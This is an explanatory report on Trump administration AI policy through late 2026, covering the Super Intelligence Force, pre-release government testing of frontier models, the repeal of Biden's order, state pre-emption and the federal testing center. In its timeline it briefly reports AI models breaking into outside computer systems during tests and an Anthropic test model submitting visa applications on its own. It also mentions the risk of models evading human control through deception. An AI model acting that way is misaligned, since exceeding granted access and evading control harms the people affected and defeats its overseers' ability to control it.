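# The Super Intelligence Force and the Trump administration's change of approach to AI risk

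## What the Super Intelligence Force is and what would count as a change of policy

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said in his social media post that the Force would coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, by contrast, told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would assess the risks and opportunities of AI while preventing overregulation, according to the AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report.

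Until then the Trump administration had mostly removed AI rules or opposed new ones. The Force's job of studying the risks of AI looks like a departure from that record, but it also has the job of guarding against overregulation, which looks like more of the same. This leaves open how far the policy changed.

Some of the evidence for a change of policy is older than the Force. In June 2026 the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed its earlier steps on AI with some pride: the end of President Joe Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies, a 2025 plan to remove "onerous regulations", and an order against differing state laws. It drew up this list to introduce a new order, which set up government testing of powerful models before their release. Yet on 29 September, five days before Trump announced the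 Force, Vice President JD Vance was still praising the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### What a company has to obey

Much of the argument over AI policy turns on the kind of document in which a policy appears.

An executive order is a written directive from the president telling officials of the executive branch to do something or stop doing it. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains that each order cites the authority on which the president relies. AI companies are not part of the executive branch, so an order affects them only through an agency that already has some power over them, often financial. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep the federal government from using AI models with ideological biases. A company may ignore this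 condition and lose the government as a customer. That could be costly, since in May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

An order can also draw on a power that Congress has given the president. In October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. That requirement lasted only as long as the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump then issued an order, which appears in the notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directing his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

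A statute, or act of Congress, can bind companies directly, set fines or prison terms for violations, and give an agency the power to inspect a product or stop its sale. A new president cannot cancel it by signing an order. The national legislative framework for AI that Trump unveiled in March 2026 is only a proposal, and companies have no obligations under it until Congress passes a law. Existing statutes can matter more than new proposals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two models of the AI company Anthropic off the market using export powers that Congress had granted without frontier AI in mind.

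A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can choose whether to sign and may later withdraw from, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a set of safety commitments that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can sue companies that deceive the public, and it has done so over broken privacy promises. Whether a broken safety pledge would count as deception depends on its wording and on what the company told its customers.

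A White House task force has less legal power than any of these instruments might suggest. It is a group of officials who meet, gather information, coordinate their agencies and advise the president. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, an arrangement that gives it no power to fine a company or hold back a product. But its members have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A company could lawfully ignore a request from the Force, but it might hesitate because of the members' other powers.

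Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued on 2 June 2026, gives federal agencies instructions but only makes a request of AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the agency and due date for each task in the order. For instance, the committee responsible for national security computer systems had until 2 July to make the cybersecurity of those systems a priority. Officials who let such a date pass are disobeying the president. The order asks developers for early access to their models, up to 30 days before wider release, and a developer that declines breaks no rule.

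### Frontier models

The June order concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes them as the latest state of the art among large models. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The term has no fixed technical meaning, because a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next.

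This vagueness is a problem for a government that wants to test only some models, because somebody has to decide which ones. Trump gave much of that task to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. It runs classified benchmarks, or standard tests, to determine which models the testing framework covers, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Publishing a test of hacking skill would tell both developers and attackers what the government looks for, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA's criteria are sensible and the same for every company.

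### Why the administration says "Super Intelligence"

The Force takes its name from a separate order, Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord. He directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "It's not artificial, it's super," Trump said on 4 December in support of the change.

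Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out a week before the order that Trump was adopting an existing term. In the AI industry, "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, and its meaning includes software that filters spam. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2026 for a ban on superintelligence, he therefore did not mean a ban on everything the administration calls Super Intelligence.

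The order defines Super Intelligence broadly, as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition does not require the system to be powerful, let alone to surpass people.

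Trump also did not change what the law requires, so companies had the same federal duties concerning "artificial intelligence" on 30 September as on 28 September. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency amends them. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found that the order leaves legal definitions alone for now.

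The order also gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) gives the deadline as 28 November. The draft is a proposal for legislation, so it takes effect only if Congress passes it. A definition wider or narrower than the current one could then change which systems existing AI statutes cover. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect the draft to follow Kratsios's speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, in which he spoke of American work on testing models and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Clayton's account of the Force also shows attention to risk while resisting rules.

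The renaming has been uneven. In an October cable, the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. In December, Giella found that half of the 12 science projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names. The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

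### Four questions for each case

A president who never mentions the dangers of AI can still have a stricter policy than one who warns about them. In a hypothetical example, President Adler gives a televised speech on the danger that AI could help terrorists design a virus, and ten companies sign a pledge to test their models for that risk. One company skips the tests and faces no consequences. President Brandt never mentions danger, but an official in Brandt's government uses an old trade statute to stop a company from selling a new model abroad until federal engineers have examined it, and the company has to wait for its permit.

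Four questions keep the speeches and the permits apart:

1. What danger does the action name? Officials may cite hacking, biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. They may also cite no danger from AI at all, only the danger of losing a race to China or of smothering an industry. A new answer here shows a change in what the government is willing to say, which costs little.
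2. What must a company do, and can it refuse? The way to find out is to ask what happens to a company that declines. It may face a court, lose a contract, lose favor at the White House, or face nothing.
3. Who checks, and with what power? The checker may be the company's own staff, an auditor whom the company pays, or a government body. A checker who can demand records, run independent tests and delay a release is worth more than one who reads whatever the company sends.
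4. Is the result public? If it is not, voters, customers and rival companies have to take the government's word that a check took place and that the model passed.

The answers to these questions can vary independently. A government might test models rigorously, with the companies' consent, and publish nothing. It might also compel a company to act in one case without creating a rule for later cases, so a single forceful act is weak evidence of a firm policy. The strongest sign of a lasting change would be a duty that companies cannot refuse, checked by a body with statutory authority (power granted by an act of Congress), because that arrangement would survive a change of political mood or of president. More talk of danger, with no other change, would be a change of tone rather than policy. Dates also matter, because the Force cannot be credited with what agencies did in June.

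The renaming order is an easy test case. Its stated reasons are about the technology's promise, not its dangers. It requires nothing of companies, so they have nothing to refuse and nobody checks them. Anyone can check the agencies' compliance by looking at their websites. By these criteria, Trump changed the government's vocabulary but not its AI policy. He did say in his remarks of 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super", and he called for a little care.

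### Timeline

The Force has existed in name since Trump's post of 4 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force's 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. They run out on 12 February 2027.

- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order and has agencies' actions under it reviewed.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, which calls for removing regulations that hold back AI.
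- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models before release.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department uses export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.
- July to September 2026: AI companies disclose that their models broke into outside computer systems during tests.
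- 29 September 2026: Trump and AI company leaders sign the Accord, and Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- Mid-October 2026: The Force takes up its first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and its leaders warn companies against late reporting.

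## The policy of 2025: repeal, the AI Action Plan and the order against state laws

### What Biden had required of developers

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was 36 pages long and covered subjects as different as fraud and workers' rights. Only a small part of it placed duties on developers of frontier models. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

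The definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and were useful across many contexts. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards.

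Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

Developers above the threshold had to keep the government informed of what training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from intruders. They had to report who held their models' weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy to get the whole model) and how they protected those weights. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

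Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to report to the government, but not to publish their reports. The order did not require a license, and section 4.2 gave no official the power to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

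Biden's order did allow for more regulation later. He asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. He also told officials to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Trump White House later wrote that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That is a fair description of those clauses, except perhaps for "onerous", since nobody had yet written the rules.

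### Repeal and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. This ended the reporting requirement in Biden's order, but the Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could try to use it to require reporting again.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out what would replace Biden's policy. The aim was now to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" occurs once in the text (Federal Register, 2025), in the title of Biden's order. Trump put no new duty on developers, but gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

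An entry in the OECD's policy database (2026) calls the order a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk. Officials were to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind only the actions that conflicted with the new policy of "dominance". Other work could continue, and the testing center did, under a new name. The entry therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as revoking everything the agencies had done.

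Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of the first summit in the series. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, noted that he then declined to sign the summit's final statement.

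The dangers Vance described came from abroad. He told the summit that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He did not discuss whether an American model might itself be dangerous, either because an ordinary customer could use it to do harm or because its developer could not control it, though Biden's definition had covered both risks.

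### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counts over 90 federal actions in it. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) points out that the plan presents supremacy over China in AI as a foundation of national security.

The plan begins with deregulatory measures. The White House science office was to ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office was to work with agencies on revising or repealing them. The Federal Trade Commission was to review the investigations it had opened under Biden and seek to undo past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies with AI funding were to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before awarding it money. The White House was still fairly careful about state regulation. According to the text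 in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much.

Further on, the Plan deals with risk at some length:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** The White House wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The testing center was to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers.
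- **Biosecurity.** Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted enforcement here, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
- **Understanding and control.** The White House conceded that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposed a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on control, and on resistance to attack.
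- **Failures and attacks.** The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a center for sharing information on AI security threats, and federal cybersecurity officials were to add AI to their playbooks for responding to incidents.

The risks the Plan describes overlap with much of what had worried Biden, and the dangers from weapons and hacking are nearly the same. Loss of human control, which Biden had listed as a danger to the public, appears in the Plan mainly as a research problem that limits the military's use of AI. The larger difference is that Biden's order required frontier developers to report their test results, while the Plan let them choose whether to take part in an evaluation.

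The White House called the items "recommended policy actions" and set no deadlines, so their inclusion in the Plan is weak evidence that agencies acted on them. Agencies did act on some, and in September 2025 the testing center published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, covering their security flaws and their repetition of Chinese government positions. The president did not order testing of American frontier models for national security risks until June 2026, almost a year after the Plan, and the testing remained voluntary. It is less clear how far agencies got with the DNA screening mandate, the DARPA program and the threat-sharing center.

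There is firmer evidence of action on the Plan's deregulatory items. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. The same month, Trump ordered what the Plan had only suggested about state funding, and dropped most of the Plan's caution about states' rights.

### The order against state AI laws

With Biden's reporting duty gone, the states were the main source of new duties for AI developers. California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In September 2025 it passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair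 treatment of protected groups by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan.

A president cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption, but the federal law must come from the Constitution, Congress or an agency using powers that Congress gave it. With Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump tried to get as close to pre-emption as a president can without a new statute. The text published by the White House contains several means of pressure.

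The first is litigation. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. (The Justice Department's main link to the Force is a different task force, set up in November 2026 to address the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.) The lawyers could argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations or that it unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states. The Supreme Court made the second argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork eaten there.

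The second is money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Non-deployment money is what is left once a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

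Trump also wanted two federal commissions to produce rules or interpretations that could displace state law. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law. Suppose a state forbids a hiring model from giving results that differ by race or sex, and the developer complies by altering accurate results. The reasoning is that the altered results would mislead customers, which federal law forbids, so federal law overrides the state law. Each step is open to dispute, including whether the original results were accurate.

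Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, as well as most state rules on data centers. The order does not exempt these laws and rules from challenge by the litigation task force.

### Where pre-emption stands

A year later, Congress has passed no law pre-empting state AI laws. The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The leading House bill would override only some state rules on AI developers, and in November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

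The executive measures have moved slowly too. The Federal Trade Commission's statement was due by 11 March 2026, but it was 1 July when the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft. The draft argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" as far as it conflicts with federal regulation. The threat to withhold broadband money has lost some of its force because the money is late anyway. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that a federal official told Congress at the end of June that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer". According to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the agency in charge had issued a new policy notice by 4 September, but further guidance on the non-deployment money was not coming soon.

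Colorado is the best evidence that the pressure worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's law, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change but cannot fully explain it, because legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

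Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few legislators. Six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Was the policy deregulatory?

The 2025 policy on frontier model safety was deregulatory, though there was little to deregulate. Trump removed one substantial federal duty, the duty to report, which had been in force for little more than a year. After that, the administration spent most of its effort preventing new rules and opposing those that only states had passed.

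In other areas the administration was willing to add rules. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. He made political neutrality a condition of selling AI models to the government. In the Action Plan, the White House called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and for ways to verify where advanced chips are. Even the order against state laws includes the idea of a federal disclosure standard for AI models, though that standard is meant to displace stricter state ones.

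So the administration had no general objection to telling technology companies what to do, but it did object to making American developers answer to a government for the safety of their models. That position, which includes the Action Plan's passages on weapons and hacking, is the baseline for judging any later change. When officials spoke of those dangers in 2026, they were repeating what the White House had written in July 2025.

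### The case for the policy, and the objections

Officials most often gave China as the reason. In its strongest form, the argument is about safety as well as power. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. By staying ahead, the United States can study those risks before it has to defend against them. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will still reach the same capabilities, and the United States may first encounter them in an attack.

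This is a good argument for speed, but also for examining American models closely, because a preview helps the government only if it sees it. Biden's reporting rule had required companies to share some information about their models, including how they protected them from theft, which was one of Vance's own concerns in Paris. After the repeal, the government relied on companies to share this information voluntarily.

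Vance based his case against early rules on the cost of compliance, since large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff and small ones often cannot. For example, he blamed the European Union's privacy law for endless compliance costs and for leading some firms to block European users. He also told the summit to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, since the rule may serve the company better than the public. The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defense of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking a regulator.

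The argument is strong against broad rules that apply to every business using AI, but much weaker against the rule Trump repealed. Very few companies could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the general reporting duty applied to the largest companies and not to the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect. A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from less computing power, but Biden had told the Commerce Department to update it regularly.

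The complaint about conflicting state laws is perhaps the most practical of the three. A developer usually offers the same model in every state and may find it easier to follow the strictest law everywhere than to build 50 versions. California legislators would then set policy for Texans who never voted for them. A start-up would have to keep up with laws from 50 legislatures from its first day. Many people who favor strict AI rules would also prefer a single national law.

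The objection is that Trump tried to remove the state laws before there was a national law to replace them. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now" the day after Trump signed it. Three days later he argued, according to Broadband Breakfast, that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or to ban state regulation of AI. His legal argument is strong, and the order's design partly supports it, since Trump asked Congress for a statute. When the White House published its proposal for that statute in March 2026, EPIC's objection shifted from the president's authority to the proposal's content, which it called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

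## Government review of new models before release, from June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their own software first. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

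No federal rule had required Anthropic to hold the model back. A less cautious competitor with a similar model could have put it on sale the same week, and the government might have learned what the model could do only when the public did.

Foxxe Labs' *White House Orders AI Cyber Defense Overhaul as Vulnerabilities Surge 35% Year-on-Year* links Trump's order of 2 June to Anthropic's decision. Trump does not mention Mythos in the order, but most of its clauses concern hacking, which fits that explanation. The lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) told clients in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before the June order, when technology executives were already there for the signing ceremony.

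### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

Trump did not present the order as a change of course. In the first section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies must deal with together.

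Section 2 is about defending computers, and most of its deadlines are 30 days. The Pentagon had to prioritize protecting its own systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The budget office was to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects software flaws, and the personnel office was to hire more security specialists.

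The same section creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. When many companies use AI to scan the same widely used programs, they repeatedly find the same flaws and overwhelm the programs' maintainers with reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm reported flaws, rank them by urgency and help distribute the repairs. Trump put the Treasury in charge of forming it, with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports.

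Because taking part is voluntary, the clearinghouse depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find, according to experts in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies have some reason for caution, since attackers could use a report of an unrepaired flaw, and the NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, breaks into foreign computers as part of its work.

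Section 3 deals with frontier models before release. Trump gave officials 60 days to do two things. The first was to create the classified hacking benchmark, which the director of the NSA uses to designate a model a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
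- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organizations that get the model ahead of the public.

The 30 days end on the day the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners. Many summaries of the order wrongly suggest that they end at the public release. Ordinary customers may therefore wait through two periods, one for the government and one for the partners. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government only a few days would still comply with the order.

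The benchmark covers only hacking, whereas Biden's reporting rule and Trump's own Action Plan also covered weapons risks. Under the June order, a model that could coach a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a licensing system, and they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic, and critics have since called the whole arrangement licensing in practice.

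Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing hacking and fraud laws and creates no new offense.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share responsibility for the benchmark and the framework. It is a little surprising that the Commerce Department only has to be consulted, since it already had a center for testing AI models. Trump does not mention the center.

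Biden's reporting rule required developers to give officials their test results, but not the model itself. Under Trump's framework, officials can run their own tests, but only if the developer agrees. Those tests are better evidence than a company's account of its own product.

### NSPM-11: the government as a customer

Trump was more demanding about the AI that the government uses. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. He told these agencies to adopt AI faster and gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly bring in the newest models from several suppliers. He also required "assurance", meaning that the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies must test them. No company may be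 able to switch off or substantially alter a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

That last part is largely a response to a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the subject at the Pentagon under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. EPIC is harsher, accusing the administration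 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

NSPM-11 is good evidence that the administration will insist on testing the models it buys, but weaker evidence that it will insist on testing to protect the public. A model that obeys its commanders perfectly can still, in its commercial version, help someone hack into a hospital's computers.

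### The testing center

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The institute had no regulatory power and relied on agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in what NIST lists as a "pre-deployment" test. So the government was testing American models before release, with their developers' consent, almost two years before Trump ordered a framework for it.

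In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The change was partly a rebuke. The official statement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), began with the complaint that "censorship and regulations" had gone on too long under a false pretext. The center became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government (NIST, 2025).

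The government has kept testing models. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the center evaluate them for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, a wider range than the hacking benchmark in the June order. The center is also meant to assess Chinese and other foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties fit together awkwardly, because the people who look for dangerous abilities in American models must also argue against foreign rules for those models.

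The center was renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence". Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The sentence about industry's point of contact is the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of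 Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, while the administration was finishing its framework for testing frontier models. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

The center is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in ABC News, describes a "tiny" division that has lost staff and receives $10 million a year, the same as its first budget under Biden and about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

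Since the spring the White House has become more involved in running the center. In October a senior Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. The administration now planned to move three senior members of the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there.

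### What a review involves

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. She also reported that the Commerce Department manages the reviews, though Trump's order gave it only a supporting role. This suggests the work went in practice to the office that already knew how to do it. Shortly before the White House briefed companies on the framework in August, Semafor reported that it would probably resemble evaluations already under way.

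Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people the White House briefed on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed model (one that outsiders cannot download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks", though the latter could include more than hacking.

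During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment. The framework limits which employees can use it and calls for detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge. The order sets no pass mark, and it is not known what tests the officials run, what result would worry them or what they would do about it.

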